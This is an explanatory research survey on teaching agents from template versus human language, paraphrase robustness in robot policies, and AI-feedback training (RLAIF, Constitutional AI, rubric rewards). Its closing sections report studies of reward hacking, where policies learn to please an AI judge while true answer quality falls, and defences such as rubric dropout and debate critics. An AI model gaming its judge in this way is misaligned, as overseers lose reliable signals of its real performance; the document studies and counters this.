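The table gives success rates in per cent. An agent that put a random object in a random place would succeed 17% of the time.

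| Language encoder | Templates | Synonym for the object to move | Synonyms for both objects | Human instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretrained weights | 98 | 30 | 10 | 42 |
| No pretrained weights, typos in training | 97 | 36 | 13 | 56 |
| Pretrained word vectors | 99 | 57 | 36 | 55 |
| BERT, averaged | 99 | 94 | 57 | 49 |
| BERT with an attention layer | 99 | 93 | 47 | 43 |
| BERT with an attention layer, typos in training | 98 | 88 | 70 | 70 |
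| People | | | | 69 |

An agent without pretrained weights treats "cup" as a new symbol with no connection to "mug". BERT, an early language model, was trained to fill in missing words in a large collection of text. It gives the two words similar vectors because they appear in similar sentences, so a policy that uses these vectors treats them alike. Simpler word vectors, which don't change with the rest of the sentence, gave much less of this benefit.

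Surprisingly, the averaged version of BERT reached only 49% on human instructions. BERT produces one vector for each word or piece of a word, and this version averages them all before they reach the trainable part of the agent's network. The agent therefore can't learn to give less weight to a filler word or a misspelled fragment. But averaging can't be the whole problem, because in a simpler task with instructions like "Find a pillow", the same version reached 76% on human wording, about the same as people. The instructions in the putting task name two objects instead of one, and people made more typing errors in them.

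An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each word, did not help on its own. Hill and colleagues suspect that it adapted too closely to the template language. It helped once they added typing errors to the training instructions, giving each character a 1% chance of being replaced by one from a neighbouring key. At that rate, a typical instruction has a somewhat less than one in five chance of containing an error.

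The typos also raised success from 47% to 70% on instructions with correctly spelled synonyms. They probably stopped the agent from relying on the exact vectors of 19 template words, since random typos can't have taught it any synonyms. This indirectly supports the suspicion that a paraphrase pool helps partly by adding noise.

The match between the best agent and people is less impressive than it looks. The human figure comes from five testers who played twenty episodes, so it could easily be several points off. They failed mainly because some instructions were unclear, such as "Put a toy on the bed" when every object in the room could be a toy. Hill and colleagues conclude that their best agent was close to the highest possible score, which is plausible, although the agent and the testers may have failed on different instructions.

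### Translating people into templates

Instead of training an agent to understand people, a developer can translate what people write into template language. Marzoev, Madden and colleagues (2020), in *Unnatural Language Processing*, did this for BabyAI. When a person types a sentence $x$, their program looks for the closest sentence in the set $\tilde{X}$ of everything the templates can produce:

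$$\pi(x) = \arg\min_{\tilde{x} \in \tilde{X}} \; \delta\big(e(x), e(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $e$ is the averaged BERT vector of a sentence and $\delta$ measures how far apart two vectors are. The agent reads only $\pi(x)$, which is always the kind of sentence it trained on.

BabyAI's templates can produce about 40,000 sentences in this test, so the program searches in stages, first picking a frame, such as "put the … next to …", and then filling in each object. It can confuse "the yellow door and the red ball" with "the red door and the yellow ball" when it compares whole sentences, so it can also compare individual noun phrases.

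Marzoev and colleagues collected about 5,000 human instructions by showing people videos of an agent at work and asking what command would produce that behaviour. The success rates on human instructions were as follows:

| How the agent handles a human instruction | Success |
|---|---|
| Reads it directly | 56% |
| Reads it directly, with BERT's word vectors as input | 54% |
| Reads it directly, after further training on 2,048 human examples | 59% |
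| Reads the nearest template, by whole-sentence similarity | 59% |
| Reads the nearest template, with noun phrases compared too | 63% |

Translation without any human training data did slightly better than further training on about 2,000 human examples. Giving BERT's vectors to the agent directly did not help, which Marzoev and colleagues also attribute to adaptation to the narrow template vocabulary. The gains are modest, and more than a third of attempts still failed. Some of those failures may not come from language, because BabyAI tasks can be hard even with template instructions.

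One of their examples shows a limit of the method. The template was "put a yellow box next to a gray door", and a person who watched the video wrote "drive around and put the yellow block beside the top door". "Block" is close to "box", so that part is easy to translate. But nothing in the sentence indicates that the top door is gray. The program would have to look at the scene to find that out, and it only compares sentences.

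Li, Tan and colleagues, whose robot experiments on paraphrased instructions appear in the previous section, found a similar weakness in a newer test. They tried to match 1,398 paraphrases to the right instruction out of ten, where a wrong match would give the robot a fluent instruction for the wrong task. Counting shared three-letter sequences was enough to match 95.5% of them. The hardest cases were heavily restructured sentences in a set of tasks that differ only in which bowl the robot should pick up, such as the one "between the plate and the ramekin". Counting letter sequences matched 75.7% of these correctly, and a modern sentence encoder only 62.9%. An encoder tends to place two sentences about bowls, plates and ramekins close together even when they describe different bowls.

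Translation could work better for feedback than for instructions, because there are fewer messages. HomeGrid has only 29 templates, so a program could compare each human comment with all of them.

With some human data, the translation can be learned. Pashevich, Schmid and Sun (2021), in *Episodic Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, used ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks with instructions written by people. They wrote a synthetic version of each instruction as a list of bare commands, such as "Put Apple Table", and trained a network to translate the human version into the synthetic one. They also generated about 45,000 extra demonstrations with synthetic instructions only. These are the success rates on human instructions:

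| Training | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Human instructions only | 33.8% | 3.2% |
| Agent reads the translated text | 35.2% | 3.6% |
| Agent starts with the translator's language encoder | 37.6% | 3.8% |
| Extra demonstrations with synthetic commands | 38.5% | 5.4% |
| Translator's encoder and extra demonstrations | 46.6% | 7.3% |

Reusing the translator's encoder worked better than passing on its translations. A translation loses whatever the synthetic language can't express, but an encoder may keep some of it. Part of the gain from the extra demonstrations must come from the added practice, however they are labeled. When Pashevich and colleagues labeled demonstrations with model-written, human-style instructions instead of bare commands, success was slightly lower, at 37.4% in familiar rooms and 3.9% in new ones. Synthetic language can therefore be a useful supplement to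 human language even when it doesn't sound human.

ALFRED also contains instructions that refer to the past, such as to return to "where you were standing previously". An agent needs a memory to follow these, as it would for much human feedback. Pashevich and colleagues' agent succeeded 33.8% of the time in familiar rooms when it could use every image since the start, and 28.9% when it could use only the latest one. Memory also helps with long tasks for other reasons, so the difference doesn't measure how well the agent understood references to the past.

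### Which bridge?

In *From Templates to Natural Language*, Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025) tested much larger models on a task where people's references are often ambiguous. An LLM reads instructions for arranging coloured washers, nuts, screws and bridges on an 8×8 grid and writes a short program that places them. A simulator runs the program and checks whether the result matches the intended arrangement exactly. Kranti and colleagues trained the models further on 2,240 boards using only template instructions, then tested them on instructions written by people.

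Llama-3.3-70B's score rose from 11% to 78% on simple boards, where no arrangement repeats, but only from 7% to 15% on boards with repeated arrangements. Before this training, 72% of its answers on boards with repeated arrangements did not follow the required format. Afterwards, all of its answers followed the format, but most were still wrong.

The templates identify every position by row and column, as in "Place a blue washer in the 2nd row, 2nd column." A person wrote "Add a blue washer below the right side of the bridge" for the same step. This is clear if the board has one bridge, but if it has four identical ones, the reader has to work out which one the writer meant, perhaps from the order in which the instructions mention them. This problem is called referential ambiguity, where a phrase fits several objects even though every word is familiar. People also described whole patterns at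 once instead of one piece at a time.

Training on templates could have caused this problem by making the model expect a row and a column every time. Results from separate training runs, together with two models that never trained on these templates, suggest that it was not the main cause:

| Model | Simple boards, templates | Simple boards, people | Repetitive boards, templates | Repetitive boards, people |
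|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, trained on templates for that type of board | 100% | 69% | 59% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, no further training | 56% | 17% | 100% | 31% |
| Claude 3 Opus, no further training | 87% | 43% | 86% | 25% |
| One person | | 98% | | 76% |

GPT-4o got every repetitive board right when the instructions came from templates, but fewer than a third right when they came from people. It had not overfitted to the templates, so the human instructions must have been harder. All these models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which may well do better. But even the person in the last row, who spent about 30 hours on the test, got a quarter of the repetitive boards wrong.

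Human instructions for the two types of board differ in phrasing as well as ambiguity. Kranti and colleagues measured how similar each instruction was to the template for the same board. The median similarity was 0.98 on simple boards and 0.62 on repetitive ones. Unfamiliar phrasing could therefore explain some of the gap.

Some human instructions are wrong. In one example from Kranti and colleagues, the template asks for a green screw but the person asks for a blue one, so a model that understood the person perfectly would fail.

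Kranti and colleagues also tested the models on TidyBot, a set of household requests written by people, such as a rule about which items belong on which shelf. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B improved from 82% to 95% on objects it had not seen before, while its 7-billion-parameter version fell from 55% to 0%. Llama-3.3-70B, the best model on simple boards, rose from 0% to only 20%. The fall to exactly zero suggests that the smaller model had stopped producing the right kind of output rather than lost its understanding of English. Training on templates for one task can evidently damage a model's performance on another.

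### Robots that do the wrong task

Most recent tests of paraphrased instructions use the vision-language-action models from the previous section and a simulated benchmark called LIBERO, in which each task normally has one fixed instruction. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Para*, wrote 4,092 variations on the instructions for ten LIBERO tasks. All ten tasks start from the same scene, so only the instruction can tell the robot what to do. Here are five of the seven models they tested:

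| Model | Original instructions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.9% | 64.7% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% |

Success fell most when an instruction renamed the object. Depending on the model, it was 20 to 51 points lower with another name, such as "range" for "stove", than with the original. Training on more tasks did not solve this. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on four times as many tasks, each still phrased in only one way, lost 32.4 points on paraphrases, compared with 33.2 for the version in the table.

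Indirect requests were also difficult. Average success fell from 82.7% with the original verb phrase to about 48% when the instruction was a question or a hint, such as "The stove is still off". That hint is the closest these tests come to human feedback, because it states a fact about the current situation and leaves the robot to work out what to do.

The robots usually failed because they misidentified the task, not because they carried it out badly. Kim and colleagues compared the path of the robot's hand in each failed attempt with the average path in successful ones. Across the seven models, between 80% and 96% of failures followed a clearly different path.

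Newer models do somewhat better. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (September 2026) reported that models scored between 51% and 82% on the same paraphrases without having trained on them. The model most robust to changes in things like camera angle and lighting ranked only fourth on paraphrases, so a developer can't infer one kind of robustness from the other.

Two earlier studies seem to contradict this. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that robot policies were largely insensitive to changes in language, and *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that their outputs stayed the same even when the instruction was garbled. Both concluded that the policies hardly used the instruction.

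Li, Tan and colleagues resolved most of the contradiction by giving robots fluent instructions for the wrong task. In scenes where the objects on the table reveal the task, OpenVLA-OFT still fetched the original object 96% of the time. Where ten tasks share one scene, it never completed the original task. A policy uses the instruction when the scene doesn't reveal the task, and paraphrases can hurt its performance only when it uses the instruction. Researchers who find that human comments work as well as templates should therefore test false comments too, to check whether the agent uses what it is told.

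Evidence on language models that act as agents is thinner. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on reworded questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. The models kept roughly the same ranking, but their scores fell significantly. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and answering a reworded question is a different skill from acting on a reworded comment.

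### Where the meaning gets lost

A robot that fails on a paraphrase may still have understood it. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared the movement a robot chose after a paraphrase with the movements it would have chosen after each of the ten original instructions. For VLA-Adapter, the closest match was the movement for the correct task 67.5% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Much of the paraphrase's meaning evidently influenced the robot's actions, though not accurately enough for it to succeed.

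Yin and Zhang then ran the robot on a paraphrase but, just before the last stage of the policy, replaced the language model's output with its output for the original instruction. Success rose from 60% to 96%. The replacement itself supplied the right meaning, so this result doesn't prove their claim that the paraphrase's meaning had survived that far.

Another of their tests is more convincing. They used some of the tasks to identify 32 directions in which rewording tends to shift the language model's output, then removed those shifts on other tasks. Removing them adds no information about the task, but success still rose from 55% to 90%, though over only 20 attempts.

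Their remedy is to keep the wording away from the part of the network that processes images. They pass the instruction to a separate, frozen text encoder and give the original language model the same neutral sentence every time. After they retrained the policy this way, VLA-Adapter's success on paraphrases rose from 46.8% to 70.9%, even though its training data contained no paraphrases. Adding the text encoder while still giving the instruction to the original language model gained only half a point. Their version of the remedy for π0.5, which already handled paraphrases fairly well, gained two points.

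The feedback agents in *FOSSIL* and in the work of Xi and colleagues already use a frozen model that encodes each sentence separately, so they may avoid some of the problems that rewording causes in larger robot policies.

### What paraphrased training data can repair

The failures in these studies are of three kinds. The feedback examples in this table are made up.

| Failure | Example in an instruction | Example in feedback | Does training on paraphrases help? |
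|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary: the agent doesn't know the word or phrasing | "Turn on the hob", when training used "stove" | "That crate's in your way", when the template has "box" | Usually |
| Reference: the words are familiar but could fit several things | "below the right side of the bridge", with four bridges | "Not that one", two steps after the mistake | Not unless the data ties phrases to the scene |
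| Missing content: the sentence omits or contradicts what the agent needs, or no template has that meaning | "Put a toy on the bed", when everything is a toy | "You're making this harder than it is" | No |

Vocabulary is the easiest to repair. Li, Tan and colleagues broke down the cost of rewording by type, before and after they trained OpenVLA on paraphrases:

| Type of rewording | Change in success before | Change in success after |
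|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the same sentence structure | −14.8 points | +0.8 |
| Typing errors and odd capitals | −28.8 points | −6.8 |
| A different sentence structure | −48.0 points | −2.4 |

The training paraphrases covered synonyms and restructured sentences but not typing errors, which still caused the largest drop in performance. A developer who expects typos should include some in training, as Hill and colleagues did. Li, Tan and colleagues spent only $7.25 writing and checking all their paraphrases. But an LLM wrote all of them, including the conversational ones kept back for testing, so they may vary less than what real people say.

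Training on paraphrases can also teach an agent to treat different requests as the same, if some of the paraphrases change the task. The robot trained on paraphrases completed the original task almost as often when given paraphrases that one researcher had judged faulty as when given the original instruction. Without that training, a robot's success rate fell 40 points. Either the trained robot was ignoring real differences or the researcher was too strict, and we can't tell which from the study. Feedback carries the same risk if a pool of paraphrases includes both "you're nearly there" and "you've arrived" for the same template.

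References are harder, because a paraphrase is as precise as its template. However a program rewords "Place a blue washer in the 2nd row, 2nd column", the row and column stay in the sentence, so the agent never has to look at the board to find the right spot. To teach the agent to look, a program would have to read the simulator's state and produce phrases that make sense only on that board, such as "below the right side of the bridge". Kranti and colleagues recommend synthetic data that imitates this kind of variation. For feedback, the program would also have to refer to earlier actions and sometimes comment late, as people do.

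Paraphrasing templates adds no new meanings, so it can't supply content the templates lack. Marzoev and colleagues say their method requires the synthetic language to contain a paraphrase of every input that matters for the task. If a person complains that the agent keeps going back to a room it has already searched, and no template covers repeated searching, the agent can't match the complaint to the right meaning.

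Sometimes the best response to a comment is to ignore it. Marzoev and colleagues' program always returns the nearest template, even when none is close. A poor guess may be better than none when an agent needs an instruction to follow, but an agent that gets feedback already has its task, so it could skip any comment that is too far from every template.

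## How does this relate to reinforcement learning from AI feedback?

McCallum and colleagues cited reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in 2023 when they suggested that LLMs might do better than templates. In RLAIF, a language model's judgements become the training signal. RLAIF and language feedback both remove the need for a person to comment on every attempt. But standard RLAIF reduces each judgement to a preference or a score before the policy learns from it, whereas an agent with language feedback learns from the sentence itself.

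### How a comparison becomes a reward

RLAIF adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had a language model do the comparing. This is how they trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts:

1. They took a post and two summaries of it.
2. A larger model, the labeler, discussed in writing which summary was better.
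3. A program added this discussion to the prompt, asked for the number of the better summary, and recorded the probabilities that the labeler gave to "1" and "2".
4. The program repeated the comparison with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the results, because LLMs often favour one position.
5. A separate network, the reward model, learned from many such comparisons to score a single summary.
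6. The small model wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring summaries more likely.

Step 5 relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of summary $y$ for post $x$, then $y_1$ beats $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. When each label names a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, training minimises

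$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

A reward model's loss on a pair is 0.31 if it scores the winner one point higher than the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the loser one point higher.

Lee and colleagues trained the reward model on the labeler's probabilities instead of on a single winner for each pair. Suppose the labeler gives a summary a 0.7 probability of being better when it is listed first and 0.5 when it is listed second. The average is 0.6, which the reward model fits best by scoring that summary $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ points above the other. Near-ties therefore produce small differences in reward.

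In step 6, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\beta)\, r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ is 0.05. This penalty discourages strange text that happens to score well. It didn't work perfectly, since the trained models often ended their summaries with extra full stops or spaces, which Lee and colleagues deleted before showing the summaries to human raters.

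The raters liked the results of AI and human labels about equally:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |

On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, raters judged 88% of replies harmless after RLAIF, 76% after RLHF and 64% from the starting model. Some of the improvement in summaries came from their length. When Lee and colleagues corrected for length, the win rates over the starting model fell to 59% for RLAIF and 61% for RLHF, still about equal.

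They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The largest labeler agreed with human preferences on 78% of summaries, about as often as people agree with each other on this kind of data. The smallest agreed on only 63%, and in 56% of pairs it chose the same position after the two summaries were swapped. Even so, when a policy was trained on the smallest labeler's judgements, raters preferred its summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time.

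### Versions without a reward model

A reward model can go stale as a fixed critic can, because it learned from outputs that the policy no longer produces. Lee and colleagues' direct version has no reward model. During training, the labeler rates every new output from 1 to 10, and the program computes a weighted average,

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\, P(i \mid y, x),$$

which it rescales to lie between −1 and 1. A labeler that is split evenly between 7 and 8 gives 7.5. This needs a call to the labeler for every output, so they used the smallest one. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to those from standard RLAIF with the same labeler 60% of the time, or 56% after the correction for length.

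Another shortcut trains the policy directly on pairs of outputs, by making the preferred output more likely relative to the other. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) did this with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. An LLM judge compared 382 pairs of texts in both orders and gave the same answer both times for 307 of them. Training on 89 such pairs took 4.5 minutes. In a blind comparison on new prompts, the trained model won 18 times, lost twice and tied four times.

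### Constitutional AI

The first RLAIF system used written criticism in the first of its two stages. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted an assistant that avoids harmful answers without needing people to label answers as harmful. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution.

In the first stage, a helpful but unrestrained assistant answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. A program then asks the assistant to criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle. In one example, the assistant recommended an app, then wrote in its critique that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The program asks the assistant to revise its answer to address the critique, and repeats the cycle four times. Finally, a pretrained model learns to produce the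 revised answers from the original prompts.

The critique therefore serves as language feedback when the assistant revises its answer, but the new model never reads it. Bai and colleagues found that their largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the first answers. When they skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse, but large ones did nearly as well. For large models, the instruction to remove harmful content probably accounted for most of the improvement.

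The second stage is RLAIF. A model reads two answers and a principle and chooses the less harmful answer, and its probabilities serve as targets for training a reward model. Bai and colleagues mixed 182,831 of these AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. When the model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the trained assistant gave more extreme answers. Restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better.

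Crowdworkers judged the final assistants more harmless than assistants trained on human labels. The comparison was somewhat biased towards the AI labels, because Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels probably rewarded evasion. Training for too long also caused problems, such as overly harsh answers and stock phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

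Anthropic still uses the method. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's model Claude criticises and revises its own responses in training, guided by a much longer constitution.

### Written rubrics

Since 2025, many developers have had the judge apply a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, describe this as a standard way to train language models on tasks that have no answer to check. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $s_k$ is 1 when the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

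$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for urging the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about medication and 2 for plain language. An answer that does everything except ask about medication earns 7 of the 10 points, for a reward of 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that rewarding a correct answer is a special case of this method, in which the rubric has a single criterion that a program can check.

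Developers often combine several kinds of judge. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model, describes rule-based checkers for logic and code, a model that compares open-ended answers with a fixed reference, and a rubric judge for research reports. The rubric judge marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

### What a score loses and gains

The labeler in Lee and colleagues' system might explain that a summary gives an age that isn't in the post. The policy doesn't receive this explanation, only one score at the end of the summary, so it needs many attempts to learn which words were wrong. A choice between two summaries conveys at most one bit of information, while a pair of HomeGrid's feedback templates can convey up to 7.5 bits.

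The explanation can still change the labeler's choice. When Lee and colleagues added a request for an explanation to their basic prompt, the labeler's agreement with human preferences on summaries rose from 76.1% to 77.5%.

Rubrics keep more detail, but the program discards that detail when it adds up the points. Seven yes-or-no criteria allow 128 sets of verdicts but, if weighted equally, only eight scores. An answer that omits only the dose of a drug therefore gets the same reward as one that omits only a warning about its side effects.

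In return, the policy doesn't need to understand language, which can be difficult for small networks such as the *FOSSIL* agents. A program can also average scores from several judgements, which is hard to do with sentences. Once training ends, the policy no longer needs the judge, whereas the *FOSSIL* agents still needed their messages.

A score also keeps a judge's bad explanations from reaching the policy, such as the wrong diagnoses that Mohammadi's judge gave for some of the faults it found. Scores are therefore safer when a judge's verdicts are better than its reasons, and written feedback is more useful when the reasons are reliable and the agent can understand them.

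### Turning comments into rewards for robots

Chu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning of Robotic Manipulations via Feedback from Large Language Models*, reduced comments to numbers in a system called Lafite-RL. Every four steps, a simulated robot arm's latest movement goes to Vicuna-13B, a small open LLM. One prompt asks the LLM to interpret the scene and request any distances it needs, such as from the gripper to a button. Another asks for a verdict of "good move" or "bad move" with an explanation. A program searches the reply for either phrase and adds a reward to the one from the environment:

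$$r_{\text{llm}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the reply contains "good move"} \\ -1 & \text{if it contains "bad move"} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The program then ignores the explanation. After training, the arm worked without the LLM and succeeded at these rates:

| Task | Environment's reward only | With the LLM's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Push buttons | 41.6% | 70.3% |
| Take an umbrella out of a stand | 26.1% | 68.7% |

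The environment gives 100 points for finishing the task and nothing before that. An attempt lasts at most 100 steps, so the LLM can add no more than 25 points. This limits the harm from false praise, because an arm that is praised without finishing earns at most a quarter of the reward for finishing.

Chu and colleagues did not compare the LLM with a hand-written reward, such as a point for moving closer to the button. In *FOSSIL*, most of the benefit of feedback came from receiving it at every step, and the same could be true here. The LLM also received the exact coordinates of objects, while the policy had to use camera images and gripper readings. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that coordinates may be unavailable elsewhere and suggest more informative feedback, such as instructions for the next action.

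Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, used preferences instead of verdicts. Researchers in this area usually simulate a human judge with a "scripted teacher", a program that compares two attempts by their true rewards. This is convenient for experiments but defeats the purpose of learning from preferences, since anyone who has the true reward could train on it directly. Tu and colleagues replaced the scripted teacher with GPT-4o-mini in a system called RL-SaLLM-F:

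1. The program picks two ten-step segments from the robot's past attempts and writes out the positions of the gripper, the object and the target as text.
2. GPT-4o-mini chooses the segment that better serves the task.
3. The program asks again with the segments in the opposite order and discards the pair if the answers disagree.
4. GPT-4o-mini writes an imaginary segment that improves on the better one, and the program stores it as the winner of a new pair.
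5. A reward model learns from all the pairs, using the Bradley-Terry formula with each segment's total reward as its score, and the robot trains on this reward.

Because the imaginary segments only train the reward model, they don't have to be physically possible.

On a button-pressing task, GPT-4o-mini alone agreed with the scripted teacher on only 58.2% of pairs, when guessing would give about 50%. Early in training, both segments are often poor, and it is hard to tell which is worse. Asking twice raised agreement to 64.8%, and adding the imaginary segments raised it to 72.3%. The imaginary segments helped the robot improve, which made later segments easier to compare, but they didn't make GPT-4o-mini a better judge. The check in step 3 discarded between 34% and 38% of pairs across the four tasks for which Tu and colleagues report the figure.

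On eight simulated tasks, the robot did about as well overall as one trained with the scripted teacher, although it learned more slowly on some. It did much worse without the imaginary segments. Preferences alone evidently gave the robot too little information on these tasks, so the LLM also had to show what a good attempt would look like. An imaginary segment resembles a correction in language feedback, but the program converts it into another preference before the robot learns from it.

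A stronger judge helped too. On a drawer-opening task, GPT-4o agreed with the scripted teacher 80.1% of the time, compared with 73.9% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o cost about 20 times as much per query, which brought the 2,000 queries in a run to roughly $160 instead of $8.

### What people still write

These methods are free of human annotators only in the sense that nobody has to judge each training example. People still write the instructions for the judge and often much more:

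| System | What people provided | What a model produced |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | The rating instructions | Comparisons of outputs |
| Bai and colleagues | 16 principles, worked examples, 42,496 provocative prompts and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons | Critiques, revisions, harmlessness comparisons and 140,335 more prompts |
| Chu and colleagues | Two prompts for each task | A verdict every four steps |
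| Tu and colleagues | Task descriptions and prompts | Preferences and imaginary segments |

As with templates, one badly chosen sentence can affect many examples. Bai and colleagues say that they picked their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and that a wider group should develop them in future.

Rubrics can take people a lot of work to write. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on 402 prompts with an average of 7.4 criteria each, all curated by experts. The LLM judge cost about $12 for the whole run, probably far less than the experts' time on roughly 3,000 criteria.

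Models now do some of this writing. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors. *Rubricon* (2026) generates rubrics automatically for training on medical questions, but measures the results with expert-written rubrics on 500 prompts kept out of training. Lee and colleagues' evaluation also relied on about 18,000 human ratings.

### Learning to please the judge

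A policy trained on an AI judge's scores may learn to please the judge instead of doing the task well, which is a form of reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, such as a liking for long answers, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Noise tends to cancel out over many answers. A bias doesn't, and the policy can raise its score by writing more of whatever the judge overrates. AI judges are especially exposed to this if, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) puts it, their feedback is "low-noise, high-bias" and human feedback is the opposite.

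Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how this develops. They trained a model to answer medical and science questions, with another LLM judging the answers against rubrics. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and checked what share of them a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected:

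| Judge used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, about two-thirds of the new credit was undeserved. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only part of a multi-part criterion. Testing the judge before training would have given little warning, since it wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria in the untrained model's answers.

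A good judge doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. The panel compared a model's answers to medical prompts from before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. Using the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. Listing every way an answer could be wrong is much harder than listing facts it should mention.

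Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern by grading one model's answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge. On medical questions, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias couldn't make its score fall while the training judge's score rose.

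The evidence is clearest in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve problems graded by a weaker judge that didn't have the answers. As training continued, the rewards rose while the share of correct solutions fell.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but also notes that rubric rewards depend strongly on the judge's quality. These findings may be compatible, because the policy can't learn to cause random errors but can learn to cause errors that depend on how it writes.

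The danger comes from rewarding the policy for the judge's approval, and only some uses of language feedback do that. The *FOSSIL* agents learned by imitating recorded attempts, so training did not push them to seek praise, although false praise could still mislead them. An agent such as LAGEA's robot arm could in principle learn to exploit errors in its feedback, because a program converts that feedback into rewards.

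### Ways to keep the judge honest

Rules can cover anything a program can check. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives its judge tools for gathering evidence and ranks answers by how many hard rules they satisfy, using vaguer principles only to break ties. A policy can't use persuasive wording to get around a rule about answer length, but such rules can't be used to check whether medical advice is sound.

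When a criterion needs judgement, a developer can combine scores from several models. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several leading models score each criterion and uses the median to train a smaller judge, so that one model's mistake has little effect. This works less well if the models make the same mistakes. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions.

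Yang and colleagues make the rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at each training step. Ignoring half of them raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

Kenton and colleagues added a critic that argues against each solution before the judge decides. The same model writes both the solutions and the critiques. If the judge accepts a solution in six of eight tries, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. Without a word limit, the critic could also exploit the judge's preference for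 length, and its critiques grew longer and won almost every time. They therefore limited critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for useful explanation.

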